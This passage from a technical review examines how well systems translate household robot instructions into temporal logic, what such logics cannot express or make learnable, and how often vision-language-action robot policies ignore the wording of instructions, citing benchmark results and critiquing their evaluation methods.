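The verification scores probably overstate how often the systems produce the right formula. NL2TL scored 46.2% in the warehouse, but with the prompt used for that score, no model grounded every proposition correctly in more than 8% of sentences, so most of the formulas that passed seem to have contained a wrong proposition. One warehouse sentence requires that at every moment the robot is delivering a bench, waiting or looking for a wine glass. A formula that has `cup` instead of `wine_glass` gives the right verdict on any trace where the robot only waits. English and colleagues also publish an "end-to-end" accuracy,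 but eight of its nine figures are identical to the verification figures, so it too seems to measure agreement on two traces rather than equivalence.

Some of the drop comes from how English and colleagues set up the test. None of the three systems came with a grounding step for these worlds, so they added one by prompting GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, all weak models by 2026 standards. The printed warehouse description lists the actions but not the names of the 80 objects. If the prompts contained nothing more, the models had to match "long chair" to `bench` without a list of object names. Lang2LTL could search a description of every landmark and seldom picked the wrong one. The benchmark therefore shows that placeholder scores leave out a difficult step, but it doesn't show that grounding has to be this poor.

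The perfect translation score also needs a qualification. All the sentences in VLTL-Bench come from 43 templates, so the training data can include every sentence pattern in the test.

### Ruling out ungrammatical formulas

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) presents GraFT, a translator that cannot produce an ungrammatical formula. A small language model, BERT, first labels every word with 0 or with the number of the proposition it belongs to. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there," the words "asset" and "it" get the same number. GPT models instead rewrite the whole sentence to insert placeholders, and they sometimes change its wording. In one example, GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually" before the sentence reached the translator.

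A T5 model then writes the formula token by token. At each step, a parser lists the set `V_t` of tokens that the grammar allows next, and the model's probabilities become

`p'(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u in V_t} exp(z_u)` for `v` in `V_t`, and 0 for every other token

where `z_v` is the model's score for token `v`. This leaves at most 20 choices out of about 32,000. GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model spends no effort on learning to avoid impossible tokens.

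The tests used 1,000 sentences from each of three older datasets: Cleanup World, GLTL (also about coloured rooms) and Navi (a grid world with objects to collect). After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT correctly translated 99.9% of the sentences from Cleanup World, 99.8% from GLTL and 99.1% from Navi. NL2TL, which used GPT-4 to insert the placeholders, scored 96.7%, 96.2% and 90.0%. With 500 training examples, GraFT scored 97.7%, 91.5% and 85.0%.

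The results are much worse on unfamiliar data. When GraFT was trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, it scored 63.2% on Cleanup World, 41.1% on GLTL and 21.2% on Navi. NL2TL did worse, scoring 60.2%, 23.1% and 14.6%. Unfamiliar sentences don't fully explain the low scores, because in the same runs GraFT scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets it had trained on. Still, the figures near 99% are for sentences that closely resemble the training data, and people won't give a new household robot 2,000 training examples before they talk to it.

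### Fixed questions and frontier models

Schön and colleagues turn translation into a series of multiple-choice questions. For a simple command, the questions might be whether the robot must visit a place, which place, whether it must avoid one, and which one. A classifier with 421 million parameters picks the answers, and a fixed program assembles them into a formula. One version answers every question in a single pass. Another handles nested formulas by choosing the symbols of the syntax tree one level at a time. The book formula would take five passes, starting with AND, then F and W, and so on down to `book_on_sofa`.

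A translator can only be right if it is able to express the right formula, so its accuracy is a product:

`P(correct) = P(expressible) × P(correct, given expressible)`

On a set of 678 commands about numbered places and objects, the question list covered 674 of the reference formulas, or 99.4%. Overall accuracy was 80.0%, so the classifier must have answered correctly for about 80.5% of the covered formulas.

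The book errand shows the effect of a gap in the list. For "keep out until", Schön and colleagues use the strong U, although the older catalogue they cite has W. Their single-pass translator would therefore require the floor to dry, however accurate the classifier was.

They also tested two of the strongest language models of 2026. All figures are percentages of formulas logically equivalent to the reference.

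| Translator | 678 commands with numbered places | 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 599 mine rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Fixed questions | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best local language model without fine-tuning | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

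The frontier models had rules and examples in their prompts but no special training, and Schön and colleagues ran each once. The small classifier comes close on the rover commands because its designers built the question list around exactly the formulas the rover needs. It translates such a command in about 0.06 seconds on a laptop and 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, which matters underground, without a network.

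Opus 5.5 would get ten rover commands in a row right about three times in four at 97.2% accuracy, and about one time in twenty at 74.0%. The nested set is deliberately hard, with 249 formulas over five colours, each in eight wordings, and few people would give a robot such instructions. But the result shows that better language models have not removed the problem of scope in complicated sentences.

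All the translators in this comparison received a list of possible propositions, so none of them had to work out that a "long chair" is a bench. The results are therefore closer to the translation rows of VLTL-Bench than to the verification rows. It is still unknown how well Opus 5.5 or Astra would do at grounding in the warehouse.

### When the reference is wrong

Even logical equivalence only measures agreement with the reference formula, and some reference formulas do not match their own sentences. The GraFT paper by English and colleagues translates "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as `F(red_room AND F green_room)`. The formula does not mention the box, and its names appear to refer only to the robot's location, so a robot that goes to the red room and then the green room without the box would satisfy it.

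A sample from VLTL-Bench has a less obvious fault. Its stilted English sentence says that photographing a motorcycle must continue until changing the east light to red "holds infinitely often". The reference formula has the form `photo U G F red`. If the light turns red infinitely often, `G F red` is already true at the first moment, so the "until" ends immediately and no photo is necessary. The formula is therefore equivalent to `G F red`, and a translator that ignored the motorcycle would get full marks.

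VLTL-Bench, the rover set and the main part of the benchmark by Ye and colleagues measure how well a translator recovers a known formula, which is probably easier than finding out what someone wants. In all three, the formula came first, and a template or a language model then wrote a sentence for it. The intended meaning is therefore certain, but nobody had a real purpose when the sentence was written. Someone who wants a book on a sofa starts from that purpose and may never have considered what should happen if the floor stays wet. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

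### Kinds of error

Most translation errors fall into five kinds, all of which can occur in the book errand.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry))` | The kitchen rule starts only when the robot has the book, so it may cross the wet floor to fetch it |
| Wrong order | `F holding_book AND F book_on_sofa AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry)` | If the book starts on the sofa, the robot may pick it up and leave with it |
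| Dropped constraint | `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa)` | The robot may carry the book through the wet kitchen |
| Wrong referent | `book_on_armchair` in place of `book_on_sofa` | The book ends up on the wrong piece of furniture |
| Invented detail | U in place of W | The errand fails unless the floor dries |

A syntax check finds unclosed brackets and operators with a missing argument. If it also has a list of known propositions, it can reject a name that doesn't exist, such as `book_on_settee`. All five formulas in the table would pass if the house has an armchair. GraFT and the fixed-question method produce only well-formed formulas, so a syntax check would catch none of their mistakes. Nearly 79% of GraFT's translations were wrong when it was tested on Navi without training on it.

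Planning exposes some valid but wrong formulas. If the robot has no way to dry the floor, a planner given the U version will report that no plan exists, and someone will investigate. Mistakes that make the formula more permissive are harder to notice. Without the kitchen rule, the planner finds a shorter route, the robot follows it, and a monitor confirms that the trace satisfies the formula.

The most common type of error depends on the test. In VLTL-Bench, NL2TL got the operators right every time when it had the correct placeholders, so wrong referents account for much of its lost accuracy. Schön and colleagues examined one training run of their classifier that used only the original training sentences. In 96% of its errors on the nested sentences, the operators were arranged incorrectly.

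### Asking the person

If a sentence leaves something open, a better translator can only make a better guess, so Fang and colleagues built ClarifySTL to ask the user. It translates into signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with numerical quantities and time limits. If a requirement is vague, meaning that it leaves out something like a number, the system asks for the missing information. If a requirement is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more plausible readings, the system generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, compares the results and asks about the point on which they differ. A system like this might generate both the U and the W version of the kitchen rule and ask whether the robot may finish while the floor is still wet.

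Ten graduate students and researchers answered the questions. On two existing datasets, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, ClarifySTL matched 67.1% and 70.7% of the reference tokens, compared with 52.8% and 57.2% for the best earlier system. Its formulas had the same truth value as the reference formulas on 82.7% and 84.9% of sampled traces, up from 70.3% and 73.6%. For requirements that were initially vague or ambiguous, human judges accepted 91.5% to 98.4% of the final formulas, depending on the type of defect.

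The participants all had at least three years' experience with STL, so unlike the average householder, they knew why the system was asking and what a useful answer looked like. Asking also didn't always help models without special training. Fang and colleagues prompted five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, to find the defects and ask about them. Compared with translating directly, all five did better on DeepSTL and worse on STL-DivEn. Judging by these two datasets, asking about the wrong things can leave a model further from the reference than asking nothing.

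A good answer can still lead to a wrong formula. The worked example in the paper starts with a requirement that if signal x1 exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x2 will decrease for the next 30 seconds. In reply to the system's questions, the user explains that the decrease is 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces

`F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) -> G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)`

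where the brackets give times in seconds and the arrow means "if, then". Because the second half lies outside the F, its 30 seconds start at time zero. If x1 crosses 0.2 at second 100, the formula restricts x2 during the first half-minute, long before the crossing. The decrease of 0.5 has also become a ceiling of 0.5. So the user resolved the ambiguity, and the last translation step introduced a scope error and an invented detail.

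The system nl2spec involves the user later, translating parts of a sentence separately and letting the user correct these translations before it combines them. A user who sees "keep out of the kitchen until the floor is dry" next to `NOT in_kitchen U floor_dry` has a much smaller formula to check, but must still know how U differs from W. English and colleagues left this feature out of their comparison, so the nl2spec scores in VLTL-Bench don't show how much a user's corrections would help.

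### Calculating and abstaining

Numerical errors need a different remedy. An STL formula for "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" has to contain 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second. In ReasonSTL, the language model decides which calculations are needed and passes them to ordinary programs that parse durations, convert units and do arithmetic. Ye and colleagues train the model with rewards for sound intermediate steps, but cap these according to whether the final formula is correct, so plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong formula gets little reward. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed earlier systems. Their benchmark contains 28,880 pairs in English and Chinese, 73% of which require some calculation. The tools prevent wrong numbers, but the model still chooses the scope and order of the operators.

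ConformalNL2LTL (2025) aims to bound the rate of translation errors. According to English and colleagues, it treats translation as a series of questions and passes a question to a person when a statistical test indicates that the translator's confidence is too low. The test comes from conformal prediction, a general method for attaching guarantees to any model's output.

In its standard form, the method starts with `n` calibration examples whose right answers are known. Each example gets a score that is high when the model found the right answer implausible. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate `α` and sets the threshold at the score with rank `⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉`, counting from the lowest. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score. For a new sentence, the system keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold, and then

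`P(the right answer is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α`

If only one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise it asks.

The guarantee assumes that the new sentence and the calibration examples are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. Calibration on warehouse commands gives no guarantee for what people say in a kitchen. "Right" again means agreement with the reference, so if the references use U wherever people meant W, the method will certify U. The guarantee also depends on the person recognising the right answer when the system asks for help.

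The bound is an average over all sentences, so a translator could meet a 10% limit while making almost no mistakes on short commands and many on nested ones. The limit also doesn't apply separately to the formulas that the system accepts without consulting a person. If the system consults a person about 80% of sentences and all its errors fall in the other 20%, half of the formulas that no person checked could be wrong while the overall error rate is still 10%.

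## What can an instruction ask that temporal logic cannot state?

Better translation cannot fix every failure. The instruction may contain a word that matches no proposition, or require something that LTL cannot express. Even with the right formula, a robot that learns by trial and error may not be guaranteed to learn to satisfy it.

### Words without a detector

Suppose the person adds to the book errand: "Do it carefully, leave the lounge tidy and don't annoy anyone." The syntax is easy:

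`G careful AND F(book_on_sofa AND lounge_tidy) AND G NOT annoying`

A planner can use this formula once someone writes tests for `careful`, `lounge_tidy` and `annoying`. Writing those tests is the hard part, and the formula doesn't help with it.

An engineer can replace a vague word with something measurable. Cohen and colleagues mention a rule that a robot must always carry a full cup of coffee upright. The rule captures part of carrying coffee carefully, and a tilt sensor can check it. For the book, the engineer might cap the gripper's speed and set a minimum distance from the vases, but a robot could stay within both limits and still crease the pages.

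The alternative is a classifier trained on people's judgements, such as their ratings of photographs of rooms as tidy or untidy. It may handle cases the engineer did not think of. But the classifier's weights then define "tidy", so a person who reads `lounge_tidy` in the formula learns no more than they would from the English word.

Tidiness also comes in degrees, so somebody has to choose the point at which the proposition becomes true. Annoyance is even harder to express as a proposition, because it depends on what other people think. Vacuuming can wake a sleeping child, or bother nobody if the house is empty, and the robot may never detect which happened.

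English is often vague about physical things too. Cohen and colleagues point out that an apple "to the left of" an orange could be in many positions. Whoever writes a formal target has to settle such questions in advance, which is worth the effort only if the answer matters.

### Every other night

Some requirements have no LTL formula even though their propositions are clear. One example is the instruction "Empty the bin every other night, starting tonight; on the nights between, do as you like." Let each moment of the trace be one night, and let `p` mean that the robot empties the bin. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula over `p` expresses this pattern.

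The proof uses the operator X ("next"), where `X p` means that `p` is true at the following moment. A tempting translation is

`p AND G(p -> X NOT p) AND G(NOT p -> X p)`

but this forces strict alternation. It would forbid the robot to empty the bin every night, which the instruction allows.

Wolper considers traces on which `p` is true for the first `i` nights, false once, and true on every night after. He shows that a formula with `n` uses of X has the same truth value on all such traces with `i` greater than `n`. Each X moves one step ahead, while F, G and U can reach any distance ahead but do not count the steps. A formula with three Xs therefore has the same truth value for a robot that skips only the fifth night and one that skips only the sixth. The fifth night is compulsory and the sixth is optional, so the formula must give the wrong result for one of them. The same argument applies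 to any number of Xs.

An automaton can represent the instruction with three states: tonight is compulsory, tonight is optional, and the robot has failed. A reward machine can alternate between compulsory and optional nights in the same way and deduct a point for each compulsory night the robot misses. Since LTL cannot state this instruction, some automata have no equivalent LTL formula.

The gap is easy to close once an engineer notices it. If the robot's clock supplies a proposition `bin_night`, then `G(bin_night -> p)` is enough, because the labelling function does the counting. For a single week, `p AND XXp AND XXXXp AND XXXXXXp` also works. Wolper's own remedy was to add operators defined by simple grammars, and he proved that checking whether a formula can be satisfied remains PSPACE-complete, as in ordinary LTL. A translator that outputs only standard LTL over a fixed list of propositions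 has none of these options and can at best produce a formula that is nearly right.

### Preferences, risks and priorities

People also tell robots what they would prefer: "Put the book on the sofa, or on the armchair if you can't, and on the floor only as a last resort." A formula is either true or false on each trace, so it cannot rank these three outcomes.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by asking which rankings of policies each can produce. An LTL objective ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. A Markov reward ranks them by

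`E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]`

where `R` is the reward for a single step and the discount `γ`, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward machine uses the same sum, but its rewards also depend on the machine state. The results for three tasks, in household form, are:

| Task | LTL | Reward machine | Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the sofa to the armchair, and the armchair to the floor | No | Yes | Yes |
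| Set the lamps in the hall and the study to different colours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stay out of the kitchen for ever, with every policy that risks entering ranked equally low | Yes | No | No |

In the first task, suppose each of three policies always leads to its own one of the three outcomes. Each policy then satisfies any given formula with probability 0 or 1, so a formula can separate the policies into only two ranks. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank all three.

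In the second, the robot walks back and forth between the two rooms and sets the lamp to red or blue on each visit, without seeing the other lamp. If it chooses red in the hall, blue must get a higher reward than red in the study, and the reverse if it chooses blue. A Markov reward for the study cannot meet both conditions because it cannot depend on what the robot did in the hall. A reward machine can store the last colour, and an LTL formula can require the colours to alternate.

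The third task concerns a policy that leaves the hall for the kitchen with probability `α` at each step. On an infinite run, even a tiny `α` makes the robot enter eventually, so the probability of satisfying `G NOT in_kitchen` is 1 if `α` is zero and 0 otherwise. If the robot instead earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the hall, with `γ` at 0.99, the expected total is 100 when `α` is zero and about 99.02 when `α` is 0.0001. Subramani and colleagues prove that the value of any Markov reward or reward machine changes gradually like this, so it cannot drop suddenly when `α` rises above zero.

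This is a weaker point in favour of LTL than the table suggests. Both objectives rank the policy with no risk first. They disagree about imperfect policies, and most householders would prefer the reward's ranking, since a robot that strays once in 10,000 steps is better than one that walks straight in. Over an errand of 1,000 steps, the formula would also rank the safer robot higher, because that robot would satisfy it with a probability of about 90%. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often ends before reaching the best policy.

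There are some preferences that none of the three formalisms can express. Suppose a person wants the book to arrive at least half the time and attaches no value to greater reliability. An objective that scores each run and takes the average cannot capture this. If success scores higher than failure, always succeeding must have a higher average than succeeding half the time, but the person is indifferent between them. This indifference violates the standard axioms of rational choice, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are reasonable. A strict priority, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", is easier to defend. They show that some priorities of this kind cannot be represented by any single numerical score.

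LTL also cannot compare one run with another. "Treat every guest the same way" is a requirement on a set of runs, so a monitor that checks each run separately cannot detect unequal treatment.

A more expressive formalism is not necessarily a better choice. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms they studied are too hard to optimise in general, but they did not test this. They considered only policies that choose actions from the current state, with no memory of earlier states.

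### Learning a formula from limited experience

A planner with a correct model of the house can work with `G NOT in_kitchen`, but this is harder for a robot that has to learn how the house behaves. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth value is settled on every trace after the same fixed number of steps. "Out of the kitchen now and at the next step" is finitary. `F book_on_sofa` and `G NOT in_kitchen` are not, because the robot may deliver the book or enter the kitchen at any later time.

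The guarantee requires the learner to produce, after `N` training steps and with probability at least `1 − δ`, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within `ε` of the best possible. `N` may grow polynomially with the size of the environment, `1/ε` and `1/δ`, but may not depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

A simplified version of their example has two states, the hall and the kitchen. The robot must never enter the kitchen, and it can wait on the left or right side of the hall. One side is level, but the other slopes, so a robot waiting there slides into the kitchen with probability `p` at each step. The robot doesn't know `p` or which side slopes.

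If it never slides during training, the two sides look identical and it can only guess where to wait. A wrong guess violates the formula with certainty, because on an infinite run the robot will slide sooner or later. The chance of `N` training steps without a slide is at least `(1 − p)^N`, and in one of the two possible houses the robot then guesses wrong at least half the time. The error rate can therefore stay within `δ` only if `(1 − p)^N / 2 ≤ δ`, which gives

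`N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)`

For an error rate of 10%, the robot needs at least 161 steps if `p` is 1%, and about 1.6 million if `p` is one in a million. The house has two states in both cases, so no number of steps calculated from its size is always enough.

The difficulty goes away with a deadline, such as when the robot only has to stay out for 100 steps. If `p` is one in a million, waiting on the wrong side still succeeds 99.99% of the time, so the mistake hardly matters. `p` would have to be about 0.0001 to lower the success rate by one percentage point, and a slide that frequent would probably show up within tens of thousands of training steps.

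Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms in a small world where the robot must eventually reach a target and can fall into a trap instead. As they lowered the probability of leaving the starting state from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that robots will learn badly in ordinary houses. Learners face the same problem when they maximise average reward over an infinite run, so the logical notation is not the cause. Discounting avoids the problem by giving little weight to the distant future.

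### Ways around the limits

Richer logics can express some of the missing requirements. STL can express part of "carefully" as a speed limit that holds for ten minutes, though Subramani and colleagues treat it as equivalent to LTL when states and time are discrete. A probabilistic logic can require the book to arrive with probability at least 0.9. Cohen and colleagues note that first-order logic adds quantifiers, so "put every mug in the dishwasher" does not need a separate proposition for each mug. None of these logics defines "tidy", and a more expressive logic can require more computation. Wolper points out that LTL with quantified propositions can state the bin rule, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

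The simplest way to restore learnability is to set a time limit, such as the life of the robot's battery. Using finite traces is not enough if they can be arbitrarily long. Knowing the smallest transition probability in the environment also restores the guarantee, but few people could supply that number for a house. Yang and colleagues describe another algorithm that reports how far its policy may be from the best one, but in the worst case the reported gap is 1, which is uninformative.

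Other researchers weaken the operators. In geometric LTL, each operator applies for a random length of time, so "always" means "until this operator expires". If it expires with probability 0.001 at each step, a sloping floor where `p` is one in a million causes a violation in only about one run in 1,000. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are learnable. Even if they are, a person who reads `G NOT in_kitchen` will take it to mean "never", while the robot optimises a weaker objective.

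It may be better to formalise less. The kitchen rule has clear propositions and a strict meaning, so a planner can use it to discard unacceptable plans, and a language model can then choose the most careful or considerate of the rest. This also puts safety before convenience without combining them into a single score. But the method enforces only the requirements that somebody managed to formalise. If "don't wake the baby" stays in ordinary language because nobody has a reliable test for it, the system treats it as only a preference, however strongly the parents feel about it.

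### Does an end-to-end policy escape?

An end-to-end policy accepts "carefully", "every other night" and "treat every guest the same way" without a parsing error. But it would also return an action for a nonsense sentence, so accepting an instruction does not show that the policy follows it.

The policy's clearest advantage is with vague words. If people demonstrate careful and ordinary deliveries and label which is which, a network can learn the difference without anyone defining it. Somebody still has to judge whether the robot was careful, either by watching it or by writing the detector that the formal approach lacked. Published systems offer little evidence on this point. The example commands that Cohen and colleagues collected mostly specify objects, places and order, and none contains a word like "carefully".

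Requirements that depend on the past are no easier for the network. A policy that receives only the current image and the sentence has no record of whether it emptied the bin last night, so it needs a memory or a calendar in place of the automaton's states. If developers train the network with a Markov reward, that reward still cannot express the two-lamp task, regardless of the instruction.

The learnability theorem covers every algorithm that learns from sampled transitions, including one that trains a large neural network. Demonstrations can add information that these samples lack, since a person who knows which side of the hall is safe can wait there. The robot may then copy the right behaviour, but it isn't guaranteed to behave correctly in a house where the slope is on the other side.

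A tester can check whether a policy responds to "carefully" by giving it the same scene with and without the word in the instruction and comparing the movements. If the movements never differ, the word had no effect, but a difference would not prove that the robot was careful.

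## Do end-to-end policies do what the words say?

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) often does the same thing as before when researchers change the instruction but keep the scene the same. The way developers train these models explains much of this.

### Training by imitation

VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, write the usual objective as

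`maximise over θ:  E[ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, l) ]`

where `o_t` is the images and joint positions at time `t`, `l` is the sentence, `a_{t:t+H}` is the next short run of actions, and `θ` stands for the network's weights. The average runs over the demonstrations, so the policy learns to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. The objective doesn't check whether the policy used the sentence.

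Most VLAs begin as a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text, and developers add an action head that outputs movements. OpenVLA, an open-source model, chooses actions as tokens, much as a language model chooses words. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, which Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, describe for their own policy. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated action `a` with random noise `x_0`:

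`x_τ = (1 − τ) x_0 + τ a`

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict `a − x_0`, the direction from the noise to the action. When the robot runs, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps to produce an action.

### When the scene gives away the task

Suppose every demonstration in the study shows a book going to the sofa, and every demonstration in the dining room shows a cup going to the sink. The room then determines the sentence, so

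`p(a | o, l) = p(a | o)`

throughout the training data. A policy that ignores the sentence can fit these demonstrations as well as one that uses it. If the study demonstrations instead covered `k` equally common errands that all began from the same view, a policy without the words could succeed at most `1/k` of the time.

Nearly all the tests below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves groceries and kitchenware. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and researchers usually test on 40 of them, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) reports that LIBERO typically has only one task for each arrangement of the table, with ten exceptions. The standard test also reuses the training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction, objects and goal stay the same, and that the objects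 move too little for a person to notice. A model can therefore score above 90% on many of these tasks while hardly using the instruction.

Hou and Zhao also cite an audit by Wanna and colleagues, which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets were linguistically unique. By itself, this repetition is more likely to leave a policy unprepared for new wording than to make the words redundant. If a dataset had only two sentences, "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the cup in the sink", the policy would still have to tell them apart whenever the kitchen looked the same.

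### Changing the scene and the wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a faster action head and an extra wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | |
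| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 62 points |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60 points |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 40 points |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 30 points |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 25 points |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 23 points |

For the wording test, a language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant chat, describing objects indirectly or changing how much reasoning was required. OpenVLA lost 50 points, while OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16. Fei and colleagues call the models largely insensitive to such changes, which is too strong for OpenVLA. OpenVLA-OFT might have understood the new wording or might not have needed the instructions.

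Two further tests favour the second explanation. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success hardly changed on the Object suite but fell sharply on the Long suite. Blacking out all the camera images, by contrast, reduced success to almost nothing. In the second test, they changed the target, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped nearly to zero, and in the recordings they examined, the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

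Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their tests of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, the arm made almost the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty space where the bottle usually stood. They also found that a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given both tasks, in order, in one instruction.

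Their success rates also fell to about zero when the task changed, but this result is less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal explain that LIBERO-PRO stores the new instruction inside the task file, while the usual test programs read the instruction from the file's name, which still has the old wording, so a robot could obey the instruction it received and still score zero. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5's success rate rose from 4% to 26% when it received the right instruction. The 26% figure comes from an online issue thread, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the test and could not establish which published scores have this fault. If 26% is right, π0.5 sometimes responds to new instructions, but far less often than its scores above 90% on the standard tasks suggest.

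### Different requests at the same table

Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks, each of which starts from the same state as a standard LIBERO task and differs only in the request. A simulator check confirmed that every new task is physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the 40 standard tasks and 21.4% of attempts at the new ones.

| What changed in the request | New tasks | Attempts | Success of π0.5 |
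|---|---|---|---|
| Which object to move | 38 | 760 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 13 | 260 | 0% |
| Which of several identical objects to move | 5 | 100 | 11.0% |
| Using a drawer instead of moving an object | 3 | 60 | 31.7% |

In the book errand, the second row would correspond to a robot that has only ever taken the book to the sofa and still takes it there when someone asks for the armchair. The first row combines results that range from 0% on some tasks to 80% on others. Hou and Zhao suspect that the successes come from requests that resemble the training data.

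π0.5 had no demonstrations of these tasks in these scenes, so a low score could mean either that it ignored the new destination or that it lacked a movement to reach it. Hou and Zhao report that the arm never redirected towards the new place, even when the object and the type of action were familiar, which fits the first explanation better.

### Empty, vague and shuffled instructions

Zhan and colleagues corrupted the instructions for π0 and π0.5 and counted how often the robot still completed the original task.

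| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 95% |
| Same words in random order | 89% | 95% |
| "Do something" | 26% | 47% |
| Empty | 25% | 50% |
| Most words replaced by a mask symbol | 8% | 55% |

"Do something" doesn't name a task, so when the robot completed the right one, it must have inferred the task from the scene. π0.5 did this almost half the time. But π0's drop in success from 94% to 25% shows that the words often matter, and the claim in *LIBERO-Plus* that models tend to ignore language completely doesn't hold for every model and task.

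Shuffling the words had almost no effect, which suggests that these models respond to individual words more than to grammar. But the test is easy, because most LIBERO sentences can refer to only one familiar task even when shuffled. It does not show whether a policy could distinguish "bring the book from the sofa to the table" from "bring the book from the table to the sofa", which contain the same words.

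Unusual vocabulary reduced success much more than light rewording did. With light rewording, π0 and π0.5 succeeded on 91% and 95% of attempts in the Goal suite. When instructions described objects in a roundabout way, such as calling a wine bottle a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks", the success rates were 7% and 30%.

### One clause too many

The wording of an instruction can also disrupt a policy that barely needed the instruction to do the task. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. With 40 tasks and five random seeds, plus 200 undisturbed runs, each model completed 13,400 runs, for a total of 93,800. One disturbance kept the original instruction and added one to three irrelevant clauses.

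One extra clause cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 0.5%, and that of AVA-VLA, which tracks the task's history, from 95% to 1.5%. The other five models (π0.5, UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7, TBD-VLA and CogACT) succeeded on between 55% and 69% of runs with the extra clause. OpenVLA-OFT is the same model that hardly needed an instruction on the Object suite, so its text input can evidently change its movements a great deal without guiding it to the task. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at how the two failing models format and attend to the instruction, but they did not establish the cause.

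The other five models probably handled extra clauses better than those percentages suggest. π0.5 succeeded on 97% of undisturbed runs, but on at most 76% under the mildest version of any of the 22 disturbances, including JPEG compression too light to matter much. Something in the test setup may have caused this drop of about 20 points, which Chen and colleagues don't explain. With extra clauses, π0.5 scored 69% to 71%, only slightly below its 74.5% under light compression.

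### Training against neglect

If redundant words cause the neglect, training on data that pairs the same scene with many requests should reduce it. Hou and Zhao tried this by fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations of some of their new tasks. Training on one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, but they attribute that to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one standard task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%. When they added all 40 standard tasks to the same five, success fell to 4%.

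In a broader run with 16 new tasks, success fell from 26.2% to 6.2%, and adding the 40 standard tasks raised it to only 27.5%. Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs have a fundamental difficulty with varied language. Their evidence is thin for such a general claim, because they trained a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card and judged each task on five or ten attempts.

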